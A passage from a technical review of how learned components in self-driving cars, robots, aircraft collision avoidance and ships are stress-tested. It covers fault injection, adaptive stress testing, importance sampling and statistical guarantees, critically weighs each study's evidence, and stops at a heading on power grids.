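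The car's detector usually missed animals, which were absent from its training data. A separate monitor compared the detector's output with estimates of depth and motion from the camera images. When the two disagreed, the monitor raised the estimated risk, and another program stopped the car. Esen and Liao propose using the monitor's findings to improve the detector by adding pictures of animals to its training data afterwards.

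They had already retrained the detector with an error measure that gives more weight to how much of the pedestrian the predicted box covers. A box that is too large may be inaccurate, but it is safer than one that leaves out part of the person. The retrained detector made about as many accurate predictions as one trained in the usual way, and fewer unsafe ones.

### Edge cases from language models

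Deriving scenarios from hazards depends on engineers thinking of the right factors. Systematic methods can produce many more scenarios, but most are not edge cases, the rare situations at the limits of the operational design domain. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) claims that language models can find these cases automatically.

The system runs on a laptop. One language model reads a description of the robot, its surroundings and its requirements, and proposes a test layout. A second model criticises the layout, and the first revises it. The robot then attempts the layout 50 times in simulation. If it succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times, or visits less than 75% of its targets, the first model creates similar layouts. Otherwise, the model proposes a layout that differs from its recent ones.

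The system under test was a simulated robot in a circular room, trained by trial and error to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting stationary obstacles. Hodge and colleagues compared 512 layouts from the language models with two sets of 512 random layouts. The robot completed fewer runs and had more collisions in the language models' layouts. In one of the hardest layouts, which had a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, it hit obstacles 89 times over 50 runs and ran out of time in 15 of them.

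Much of this difference may come from the number of objects. The language models usually placed 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum allowed, while the random layouts had 1 to 10 obstacles (5 to 10 in one set) and 1 to 20 tiles. The robot had trained with only five movable obstacles, so it would probably struggle with ten wherever they were placed. A fairer comparison would give the random layouts the same number of objects. The study also did not compare the language models with a search method such as a genetic algorithm.

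Hodge and colleagues use the language models' written descriptions to identify what triggers each failure, but these descriptions are not always reliable. For another of the three hardest layouts, the description mentions reduced obstacle density near the centre, which should make the task easier. Engineers would have to change one feature at a time to confirm a cause, as Fremont and colleagues did with the aircraft's shadow.

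The study is good evidence that small language models can write usable tests, although some layouts broke the 10-obstacle limit. It is weak evidence that the models find failures simpler methods would miss. It did not include moving obstacles, a road vehicle or a physical robot, and did not test whether retraining on the failures made the robot safer.

### What a tidy argument can hide

The main objection to safety cases is that a well-organised argument can make weak evidence or an untested assumption look convincing. SMIRK's construction worker is one example, since an acceptable average hid a group that SMIRK missed too often. There are at least two others:

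- The written requirement says that 99% of five-image sequences must have no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail. The team tested against a limit of 3%. With the autoencoder, 2.3% of sequences failed, so SMIRK met the limit in the test but not the one in the requirement.
- Borg and colleagues say that their 25 pedestrian scenarios cover every pair of classes. But six figures and five directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario can include only one of them. Some combinations are therefore missing, and only one scenario has a pedestrian moving straight towards the car.

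The argument also assumes that the test environment represents the one in which SMIRK will operate. This is true for SMIRK because both are the same simulator, but it would be one of the hardest claims to support for a real car. Even switching simulators might alter the results, since SMIRK's design follows that of the pedestrian-warning system that gave very different results in PreScan and Pro-SiVIC.

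Developers can respond by arguing separately that the safety case deserves confidence. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes an approach for checking whether the stated context is valid, whether the evidence is trustworthy, and whether the conclusion follows from that evidence. For SMIRK, the first check would apply to the simulator, the second would reveal the missing scenarios, and the third would test whether an average can support a claim about every kind of pedestrian. Some methods also calculate a confidence score for the whole argument, but the score depends on subjective judgements about the argument's parts.

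SMIRK's safety case also made these problems easier to find, because its requirements, counts and test list are public and anyone can compare them. That would be impossible if its makers had published only a detection rate of 94.4%. This is a good reason to publish a safety case, but publishing only helps if people outside the project check the details.

Newer guidance calls for more evidence of this kind. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends ISO 21448 to the whole life of AI components in road vehicles. According to Hodge and colleagues, it requires developers to use synthetic edge cases to look for gaps in the data and the model, and to check how well the model handles unfamiliar situations. For SMIRK, that could mean testing many more kinds of clothing. SACE, a separate eight-stage method, applies similar reasoning to a complete autonomous system and its surroundings, and uses simulation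 to find hazards and verify behaviour. Hodge and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the choice of methods to developers and that SACE gives little detail on how to run the simulations. A team following either would still have to choose and justify its own tests.

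## Driving software with errors injected on purpose

Most of the assessments so far vary the road, the light or the traffic and wait for the software to make a mistake. In fault injection, the tester keeps the scene the same and inserts an error directly. The always-wrong classifier used to define the region of uncertainty was a crude form of fault injection. Engineers can test power grids in a similar way by corrupting their measurements.

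With fault injection, a tester doesn't need to find an image that fools the network. An engineer who wants to know what happens if the car misses a pedestrian for a second can delete the pedestrian from the detector's output for that long. The result doesn't show how often the real detector would make that mistake.

### Where to insert the error

Testers can insert errors at three points:

- **Hardware.** Electrical disturbances can flip a bit in a processor. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a set-up that flips bits in the registers of central and graphics processors, where they hold the numbers they are working on, and lets the errors spread through the driving software.
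- **Sensor data.** The same set-up delays sensor messages and shifts the recorded position and angle of the sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents an open-source toolkit for corrupting camera, radar and lidar data. Earlier tools mostly covered one kind of sensor, or cameras and lidar at most.
- **Perception outputs.** The tester edits the list of objects that the perception software sends to the planner. Objects can go missing, appear from nowhere, move to the wrong place or arrive late.

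A bit flip imitates a specific physical cause, but most bit flips have no effect on the driving. Editing the object list guarantees an error that the planner has to deal with. It also covers many causes, since a dirty lens, an overloaded processor and poor training can all make a pedestrian disappear from the list. But the tester has to judge which errors are realistic.

### Six perception errors at one intersection

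Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, use "hallucination" for any wrong perception output, whichever component produced it. They linked the driving simulator OpenDS to control software written in MATLAB. The automated car had to cross a one-way street on which five cars with right of way approached from the left at up to 54 km/h. The automated car predicted when the intersection would be free and adjusted its speed to arrive in a gap.

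The researchers ran 18,356 simulations, 8,695 without injected errors and 9,661 with the injection software switched on. Both groups included ordinary sensor noise. The table shows the odds of a collision relative to the runs without injection.

| Error | What the software did to the object list | Collision odds, relative to no injection (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | Removed one of the first three cars | 5.20 (3.91 to 6.88) |
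| Blind region | Removed all cars in a sector 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.92 (3.69 to 6.54) |
| Angular drift | Rotated the cars' positions by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 (1.94 to 3.27) |
| Phantom | Added a car that did not exist | 2.23 (1.53 to 3.17) |
| Latency | Delayed the list by 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.81 (1.11 to 2.81) |
| Linear drift | Multiplied every car's distance by a random factor between 0 and 2 | 1.46 (0.68 to 2.74) |

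Working back from the published statistics, collisions rose from about 1.3% of runs to just under 4%. The effect depended heavily on the details of each error. Rotating positions by 25 degrees to the right made the odds of a collision seven times higher, while rotating them to the left had no detectable effect. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, but one of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect. Removing or inventing the third car reduced collisions. The ranking therefore applies to this intersection and this simple controller, and it could change if the traffic came from the other side. It may also understate the danger of phantoms, because there was no following car to rear-end one that braked for nothing.

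The study also reports that injection reduced the average closest distance to another car from 8.6 to 7.0 metres, but this result is doubtful. In half of the injection runs, a single random draw at the start determined whether an error was inserted. At the lowest setting, a 1% chance, nearly all of these runs contained no error. Yet the average distance at that setting fell by 1.62 metres, compared with 1.77 metres at a 50% chance. Something other than the errors, perhaps the extra computing load, may have changed how the car drove. The collision results look more reliable because the odds of a collision did not clearly change at 1% or 5% but were 8.5 times higher at 50%.

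### Choosing the moment

Nascimento and colleagues injected their errors at random times. An older tool, DriveFI, instead calculates when an error would do the most harm. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested it on two driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo.

The first experiments injected random faults by flipping bits in the graphics processor during 2,400 simulated runs of DriveAV. About 1.9% of these faults changed the commands to the car and 7.35% crashed or froze the software, but none put the car in danger. About 5,000 random injections of single faults over several weeks produced no hazards.

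Jha and colleagues give three reasons. New sensor data arrive several times a second and replace the corrupted values. Filters combine each reading with earlier ones and smooth the commands. And at most moments the car has enough room to recover. They measure this room as

$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}},$$

where $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is the distance it needs to stop. In one of their examples, another car cuts in on a motorway and $\delta$ drops from 20 metres to 2. A fault that increases the throttle at that moment causes a crash, although the same fault a few seconds earlier would probably have been harmless.

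DriveFI finds such moments with a Bayesian network, a model that links variables by arrows and gives the probability of each variable's value from those that influence it. The arrows follow the flow of data through the driving software. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the network to simulated runs, some normal and some with random faults.
2. Record every variable in a fault-free run of the scenario.
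3. For each moment and each possible fault, set the affected variable to its corrupted value and predict the car's speed and direction one step later. Keep the fault if $\delta$ was positive without it and would be zero or less with it.
4. Simulate the faults that remain.

Jha and colleagues applied this to three Apollo scenarios. Each scenario had 2,400 moments at which any of 41 types of fault could be injected, giving 98,400 possible tests that would have taken 615 days to simulate. The network selected 561 faults from the three scenarios in under 4 hours, and simulating them took another 54 hours. Of these, 460 (82%) were hazardous, meaning the car came within a metre of an obstacle or left its lane.

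The 5,000 random tests found no hazards, which makes the advantage of guided injection look slightly larger than it is. The 460 hazards that guided injection found came from a list of 295,200 possible tests, or about one in 640, so 5,000 random picks from that list should have found about eight. Many of the random tests were of other kinds, such as the bit flips, which may be why they found none. If the network overlooked few hazards, guided injection still found about 500 times as many hazards per simulation as random picks from the list would have.

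The gain was so large because the harmful faults were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 moments. In those moments, Apollo had typically just detected a pedestrian, had just begun to brake, or was in a bend with no car ahead to follow. But the network predicts only one step ahead, so it can miss faults whose effects build up slowly.

### Why long errors matter more than frequent ones

A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres between pictures if its camera takes 10 pictures a second. One missed detection therefore reduces the distance left for braking by 2 metres, and ten in a row reduce it by 20 metres.

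Suppose a pedestrian becomes visible 40 metres ahead of a car that needs about 29 metres to stop when braking at 7 metres per second squared. If the detector misses only the first picture, the car starts braking with 38 metres left and stops in time. If it misses the first ten, the car starts braking with 20 metres left and hits the pedestrian at about 11 metres per second. The detector's miss rate could be the same in both cases, for example 10 of the last 100 pictures.

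A Markov chain with two states, detected and missed, can model both independent misses and misses that cluster in time. Let $q$ be the probability that an object missed in one picture is also missed in the next. A gap, meaning a run of consecutive misses, then lasts $1/(1-q)$ pictures on average and has probability $q^9$ of lasting at least ten. If a detector misses the object in 10% of pictures independently, $q$ is 0.1 and about one gap in a billion lasts that long. Another detector can have the same 10% miss rate with $q = 0.9$ if its gaps begin less often. Its gaps last ten pictures on average, and 39% of them last at least ten.

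*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) used such chains to test Apollo. Its perception error model imitates the sensors and detector statistically by adding errors to the simulator's true list of objects, which removes the need to render images or simulate a lidar. When the car followed another vehicle to a red light, raising the detection rate reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection had a much stronger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if every gap was short.

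The intersection study supports this. Half of its injection runs used intermittent errors, which the software switched on or off at random about 70 times a second, and half used errors that lasted the whole run. The settings were the same for both, so errors were active about 18% of the time on average in each half. By the same back-calculation, about 3% of the runs with intermittent errors ended in a collision, compared with nearly 5% of the runs with lasting errors.

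Short errors can still be dangerous when the car needs several pictures in a row to work out how something is moving. Piazzoni and colleagues based another test on a fatal accident in March 2018 involving an experimental self-driving car. In the test, Apollo detected a jaywalking pedestrian in every picture but sometimes treated her as a new object. As the chance of this approached one half, Apollo could no longer estimate her speed, did not predict that she would cross the car's path and did not brake.

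### Making the errors realistic

The main objection to this approach is that injected errors may not resemble real ones. Nascimento and colleagues did not fit their errors to data, and a sensor misaligned by 25 degrees is probably rarer than a detector losing a cyclist behind a van.

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *PEM* by measuring a real detector's mistakes. They ran Apollo's perception software on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded drives with labelled objects, and compared its output with the labels. They divided the car's surroundings into zones 30 degrees wide and 10 metres deep, with four levels of visibility for each. They gave each combination of zone and visibility its own Markov chain for missed detections and its own distribution of position errors. For example, if 60 of 100 missed objects in a zone were still missed at the next label, $q$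 would be about 0.6. For combinations with few examples, they drew on neighbouring zones.

The researchers fitted separate error models for a front camera, a lidar, and a full set of camera, lidar and radar, and ran each model 500 times in each of three scenarios. With the camera alone, the car came within a metre of a jaywalker in 99.2% of runs and of a slower vehicle ahead in 61.6%. It never came that close with either of the other set-ups. By the 3/n rule, if this never happens in 500 runs, the true rate is probably below 0.6% for that scenario and error model.

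The camera detected the jaywalker about as often as the lidar did, but it got her position wrong. Position errors had made little difference in the 2020 tests, which used hand-picked errors of up to about 12% of the distance, so hand-picked errors can evidently be too mild as well as too severe.

Fitting has limits too:

- The model only changes objects that exist, so it cannot produce phantoms.
- The labels are half a second apart and cannot show how long a shorter gap lasted.
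- A thousand 20-second recordings add up to less than six hours of driving, so the rarest errors are probably missing.

Piazzoni and colleagues argue that an error model is valid only if the car behaves as it would with the real perception system. Checking this for a model fitted to real recordings requires physical tests. Comparing the sizes and frequencies of the errors is easier, but they consider it less effective.

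### Using the results in a design

Injecting errors can show which outputs need a second source. When Jha and colleagues corrupted outputs for many frames in a row, Apollo was most sensitive to errors in the steering angle and the lane markings. DriveAV was less affected when lanes or obstacles disappeared. They attribute this partly to a separate network that detects free road. Such a network helps when the obstacle detector fails, but if both use the same camera, a dirty lens could make both fail. Lidar or radar would protect better against that.

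Tracking software can bridge a gap by assuming that an object is still there after the detector loses it. In the example with 10 pictures a second, bridging five pictures would cover nearly every gap of the detector with independent misses, but would leave 59% of the gaps uncovered for the detector with $q = 0.9$. If the software bridges for longer, the car may brake for someone who has left, since a pedestrian can walk more than a metre in a second. Adding a sensor is therefore a better response to long gaps than extending the tracking. Designers can also change the controller. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) does this using a model that includes missed detections and measurement noise.

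Choosing a detector requires a score that predicts harm. The usual one is mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, point out that it ignores an object's distance and orientation. The nuScenes Detection Score adds the size of the errors. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) gives it as

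$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\text{mAP} + \frac{1}{|TP|}\sum_{e \in TP}\bigl(1 - \min(1, e)\bigr)\right],$$

where $TP$ is a set of error measures, such as position and orientation error, for the objects that the detector found. A detector with an mAP of 0.6 and an error of 0.3 on every measure scores 0.65.

*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared detection scores with closed-loop driving results. The nuScenes score predicted the results better than mAP did, though mAP also correlated strongly with them. A score based on how far detection errors shift the planned path was less predictive, and its correlation with the number of collisions was 0.77. All the drives used the same planner, and another planner might depend on different details of the detections.

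These correlations make both standard scores useful for comparing detectors, but neither score depends on the order of the pictures, so the two detectors in the 40-metre example could score the same. To tell them apart, an engineer also has to record the longest gap at the distances where the car would need to brake.

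## Aircraft collision avoidance and the Mcity test car: the likeliest failures and their frequency

DriveFI finds faults that would cause harm, even if they rarely occur. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system could fail, and importance sampling estimates how often the system fails.

### A collision-avoidance system built from a table

Large transport and cargo aircraft must carry a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and tells them how to avoid it. For many years this has been the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Its successor, ACAS X, comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018.

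Both systems usually give their first advice 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. That advice might be to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and later advice might be to climb at 2,500. The systems on nearby aircraft also exchange messages to avoid sending two aircraft in the same vertical direction.

ACAS X is a large table of numbers that a computer calculated in advance by optimisation, rather than a learned component. Engineers modelled how aircraft are likely to move and set penalties for collisions and unnecessary alerts. The computer then calculated the expected penalty for each piece of advice in each situation. In flight, the software looks up the current situation and chooses the advice with the lowest expected penalty.

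Researchers have also trained neural networks to imitate such tables, because a network takes up far less memory. These learned components only approximate the table. Where "climb" and "descend" have nearly equal scores, a small error can switch the advice from one to the other. A good result for the table therefore doesn't carry over to the network, and engineers have to check the network itself. The tests below used prototypes of ACAS X itself.

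### How adaptive stress testing works

In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues looked for near-collisions (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) between simulated aircraft that all carried ACAS X.

The method treats a run as a sequence of disturbances, one per second. Here the disturbances were the pilots' own choices to turn, climb, descend or change speed. For two-aircraft encounters, a statistical model built from American radar recordings gave the probability of each choice. The aim is to find

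$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that the run ends in a near-collision,}$$

where $x_t$ is the disturbance at second $t$ and $s_t$ is the situation at that moment. The probability matters because a pilot who swerves into another aircraft at the last second can defeat any system. Without it, a search would return many failures of that kind.

To guide the search, Lee and colleagues gave each run a score with three parts:

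- Every step adds the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely steps lower the score.
- A near-collision adds a fixed bonus.
- A run that ends without one loses points equal to the closest distance between the aircraft.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in a near-collision, the most likely one scores highest. Suppose the bonus for a near-collision is 1,000. A run that misses by 800 feet and whose logarithms add up to −20 scores −820. One that misses by 150 feet with a sum of −40 scores −190, and the higher score steers the search toward closer encounters. A near-collision with a sum of −60 scores 940, and a more likely one with a sum of −45 scores 955.

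The search is a form of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a score. ACAS X came as a compiled program that hid its internal state, so the search could not save a situation and return to it later. Lee and colleagues solved this by controlling the seeds, the numbers that fix what the simulator's random-number generator produces. Replaying the same sequence of seeds always gives the same run. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that this also avoids having to control every part of a complicated simulator directly.

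The search then builds a tree of seed sequences, a technique called Monte Carlo tree search:

1. Start at the beginning of the encounter and follow the tree. At each second, choose the seed with the best mix of a high average score and few earlier tries.
2. Add a new seed now and then, but keep the number small. After 100 visits to a situation, the limit was about 25 seeds. Without a limit, the search would keep trying new seeds and never learn which of the old ones were promising.
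3. On reaching a situation that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the run with random seeds.
4. Use the result to update the average scores along the path.

For each two-aircraft encounter, the search repeated these steps 2,000 times.

### The near-collisions it found

The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random simulation found none in the same computing time. These figures are not failure rates, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near-collision and the search then looked for pilot behaviour that would cause one. In the other encounters, there may have been no near-collision to find, or the search may have missed it.

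Several kinds of encounter recurred:

- The aircraft crossed in height just after the first advice. Simulated pilots took five seconds to respond, so an aircraft told to climb could start its climb from below the other one.
- One aircraft turned unusually fast, which left less time to respond.
- A pilot first manoeuvred against the advice and only then followed it.
- Two aircraft were about to pass safely at different heights when one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other.
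- Three aircraft each received conflicting messages from the other two. All three were then told to follow the same climb rate, so they closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation.

Lee and colleagues considered most of these encounters extremely unlikely in practice. The simulator also left out the earlier warning of nearby traffic that real pilots receive, so sudden manoeuvres are probably even rarer than the model predicts. ACAS X could prevent some of these near-collisions by intervening sooner, but it would then give more unnecessary alerts, so a counterexample is not always a reason to change the design.

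The three-aircraft problem was more important, but the developers were already working on it for both ACAS X and TCAS. Lee and colleagues reported their results to the ACAS X team to inform development and assess risk, but they do not name any resulting design change. The study is good evidence that the search can find realistic weaknesses in a compiled program, but weaker evidence that the search made ACAS X safer.

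The search also could not find failures that depended on a sensor error or a slower pilot. The simulated sensors had no noise, and the pilots always followed advisories, taking exactly five seconds to respond to the first and usually three seconds for later ones.

### Comparing the new system with the old one

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. They simulated the two systems side by side with the same seeds and changed the score to reward a near-collision under ACAS X and a wide separation under TCAS. A list of ACAS X failures alone would not show where the new system does worse than TCAS.

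The search covered 2,700 starting positions and found 28 near-collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS, from 10 of those positions. The reverse search found 39 that occurred only with TCAS, from 22 positions. The ACAS X failures often involved aircraft climbing or descending very fast. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time in such encounters. In some of the TCAS failures, the system reversed its advice while the pilots were still responding, and the aircraft passed through each other's altitude several times.

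The developers ran large sets of simulated encounters to find out which system fails more often, which neither search shows. In one set of almost 6 million, the near-collision rate was 2.18 per 10,000 encounters with TCAS and 1.74 with ACAS X, a reduction of 20%. Across three sets, the reduction ranged from 17% to 54%. In a separate set, ACAS X gave about half as many alerts as TCAS. These are rates per simulated encounter, so they don't give the risk per flight.

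### A tester that can go out of date

Adaptive stress testing has since spread to self-driving cars, flight management systems and large language models, according to the review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). Sitorus and colleagues used it in their maritime co-simulation. Their tester was learned, but the ship's collision-avoidance system it tested was a simple handwritten rule, so the study adds no results on the safety of learned components.

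When the rule detected a threat, the ship went to half throttle and turned to starboard by a fixed angle. The rule could respond to only one other ship at a time. A neural network tested it by steering two other ships, choosing up to five new waypoints for each. A trained network can be reused, whereas the tree search used for ACAS X starts again with every encounter. Training a network took about five days or more.

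In its first full trial, the tester caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic cases. This rate is a poor estimate of the risk at sea, because the other ships made no attempt to avoid a collision and the tester's score rewarded courses that would intercept the ship under test. The score discouraged sharp changes of course but did not use data on how often real ships behave as these did.

Sitorus and colleagues gave this tester memory because it could observe only part of the simulation. Over five training runs, testers with memory caused collisions in 66.8% of cases on average, compared with 65.2% for similar testers without it. This difference is too small to show that memory helps, since the results without memory ranged from 58% to 71%.

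Changing the rule so that the ship turned to port reduced the collisions caused by the original tester from 68 to 19. After further training with both versions of the rule, the tester caused 55. Most of the original fall probably occurred because the tester had learned to exploit the old rule, rather than because turning to port is much safer. Engineers who fix a system and repeat their old tests could overestimate the fix in the same way, so they should run a new search for failures before concluding that it worked.

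### Estimating a rare failure rate

Finding likely failures doesn't give the overall probability of failure. Engineers can estimate that probability with importance sampling, using runs in traffic made more dangerous.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a run $x$ in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the altered traffic. After $n$ runs in the altered traffic, the estimated failure rate is

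$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $I(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio $p/q$ is the run's weight. If the altered traffic makes a certain crash 10,000 times more common, each such crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. The estimate is then unbiased, which means that it is correct on average over many repetitions.

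Suppose a car crashes in one run in a million, and an engineer wants an estimate with a standard error of 10%. In ordinary traffic, the relative standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{nP}}.$$

Setting this to 0.1 with $P$ equal to one in a million gives about 100 million runs. Suppose the altered traffic causes a crash in 1% of runs, and every crash has a weight of 0.0001. The estimate still averages 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million, but the same formula with $P = 0.01$ gives only 9,900 runs. The engineer needs about 100 crashes either way, and the altered traffic produces them in far fewer runs.

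Choosing how to alter the traffic is the hard part. A run's weight is the product of the ratios for every decision that every car makes, so changing many decisions makes the weights very uneven. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, found that changing only a few decisions was enough, though they still relied on handmade rules to choose which ones.

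### Training only on the dangerous moments

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to make this choice. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because normal driving is rarely dangerous, so the huge number of moments that have no bearing on whether the car crashes obscure the few that do.

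Dense reinforcement learning removes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together. A moment is critical if the car could crash within a short time, such as one second. Mcity, a test centre at the University of Michigan, gives the example of another driver running a red light.

In a first experiment, the network controlled the eight cars nearest to the test car and was trained to cause crashes. Dense learning discarded 99.3% of the time steps in the training data. The network trained on the remainder learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not improve. In one crash, a car cut in and made the test car brake, and 2.8 seconds later a car from behind changed lanes into the test car's path. Dense learning skipped the 28 uneventful steps between the two manoeuvres, which made it easier for the network to connect them.

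A network that helps estimate a crash rate should be trained to make the estimate precise, not to cause as many crashes as possible. Feng and colleagues let all cars drive as they would in ordinary traffic except at critical moments, when the network set the probability that one selected car would make a dangerous manoeuvre. Its training penalised crashes with large weights, so it learned to cause crashes in ways that made the estimate more precise.

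The researchers tested the method on a simulated two-lane highway, with each test covering 400 metres. In 234 million tests with ordinary traffic, the car crashed about 37 times, or 0.158 times per million tests. In 3.15 million tests with altered traffic, it crashed about 3,210 times per million. After weighting, the crash rate estimated from the altered traffic agreed with the ordinary rate within the precision of the experiment. This is good evidence that the weighting corrects for the altered traffic, although 37 crashes are too few to compare each crash type closely.

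The table shows how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
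| Highway track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Mcity urban track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The speed-up in the first row is smaller than expected from the rise in crashes alone, because the crashes carried uneven weights. If all crashes had carried the same weight, about 9,400 tests would have been enough, instead of 91,000.

### A real car among virtual ones

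For the track tests, Feng and colleagues used a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car drove on a 4-kilometre highway track at the American Center for Mobility and on the urban track at Mcity. The other cars existed only in a traffic simulator, which tracked the real car's position and let the real car respond to the simulated ones. The test car could therefore have many simulated crashes without damage.

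Feng and colleagues plotted the crash rates for the track tests but did not state them in the main text. Working back from the number of ordinary tests required gives about 1.2 crashes per million tests on the highway track and 1.4 at Mcity. The altered traffic must have caused a crash in at least about one test in six on the highway track and one in five at Mcity for so few tests to reach the stated precision.

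These results are less certain than the simulated ones. The figures of 25 million and 21 million ordinary tests are calculated, so no independent crash count exists to check the estimates against. A set of only 117 or 156 tests could also easily miss an unusual kind of crash.

In the track tests, a real car drove among simulated vehicles, so its sensors did not have to detect them. Feng and colleagues focused on road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, and left factors such as weather to future work. The estimated rates therefore cover crashes caused by how the car responds to traffic, but not those caused by, for example, failing to see a dark lorry in the rain.

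### What can make the estimate wrong

The most basic problem is a wrong model of ordinary traffic. If drivers cut in twice as often as the model predicts, and every crash involves one cut-in, the true crash rate is about twice the estimate. More tests won't reveal this error, because the confidence interval accounts only for random variation between tests.

*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes a traffic model that produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres at one roundabout, where the real rate was 1.21. The model also reproduced the kinds and severity of crashes in police reports from 2016 to 2020. Comparing a model with real crash records is an unusually direct check, but this one covers a single location, and people may behave differently around a self-driving car than around each other.

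The estimate can also miss failures that the altered traffic rarely or never produces. This can happen even if every run that could end in a crash remains possible, which is all that importance sampling requires in theory. Suppose half of all real crashes happen in a way that occurs only once in a million altered runs. A test of 9,900 runs will almost certainly include none of them, so the estimate will be about half the true rate, yet its standard error will look small.

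A few very large weights cause a related problem. Suppose that at ten moments in a run, a car would normally cut in with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the altered traffic raises this to 1 in 2. If the car never cuts in, each decision roughly doubles the weight, and the run ends with a weight of about 1,000. If the test car crashes in that run for some other reason, the crash adds about 0.1 to an estimate based on 9,900 runs, although the true rate in the earlier example was one in a million. Such crashes are so rare that most sets of tests contain none and give a slightly low estimate, while an occasional set gives one that is far too high.

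Engineers can look for this by calculating an effective number of crashes from the weights $w_i$ of the crashes they observed:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The formula gives 100 if 100 crashes have equal weights, but about 4 if one of them weighs as much as the other 99 together. A high result is only partly reassuring, because the formula doesn't include crashes that haven't been sampled yet, and one of those could have a large weight.

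The car under test may also differ from the one used to design the altered traffic, which can make testing much less efficient. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) addresses this problem. In the maritime study, a similar mismatch made the new rule look safer than it was. Importance sampling is more robust because its weights correct for the choice of traffic, so a mismatch mainly increases the number of runs needed. Feng and colleagues found that their altered traffic also worked for a second simulated driving system without retraining, making testing about 1,000 times faster.

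### Guarantees based on clean runs

Another approach is to set a limit on the failure rate and show that the system stays below it. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, did this for two learned controllers, one that balances a pole on a moving cart and one that flies a small drone. They trained each controller on a set of scenarios and tested it on new random ones. If it failed, they added the failed scenarios to the training set and retrained it. If it passed, they widened the range of starting conditions and repeated the process.

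The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence of at least $1-\delta$, the probability of breaking a requirement is at most $\varepsilon$. By the 3/n rule, showing that $\varepsilon$ is one in a million at 95% confidence takes about 3 million runs without a failure. The guarantee is therefore practical for fairly rare failures, but very rare ones need importance sampling or a very fast simulator.

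The guarantee applies only to the scenarios that Curcio and colleagues sampled, over a fixed length of time. They chose starting conditions evenly across a region, so $\varepsilon$ is not a failure rate for ordinary use. They also tested the controllers on real hardware, where those with larger verified regions performed better. This is evidence that the simulated results carry over to hardware, at least for a cart and a small drone.

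Repeated testing can weaken such a guarantee. A controller whose failure rate is just above the limit has about a 5% chance of passing a check at 95% confidence. If a team trains and checks 20 such controllers in turn, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the team could allow each check only a 0.25% chance of a false pass, which would roughly double the number of failure-free runs needed per check.

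## Learned controllers for power transmission grids

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations to towns and factories. The learned controllers in the earlier cases mostly steered one vehicle for seconds or minutes, but a grid controller may have more than 70,000 actions to choose from and has to keep the supply running for weeks. Researchers use simulation both to train and to test these controllers.

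### How losing one line can cause a blackout

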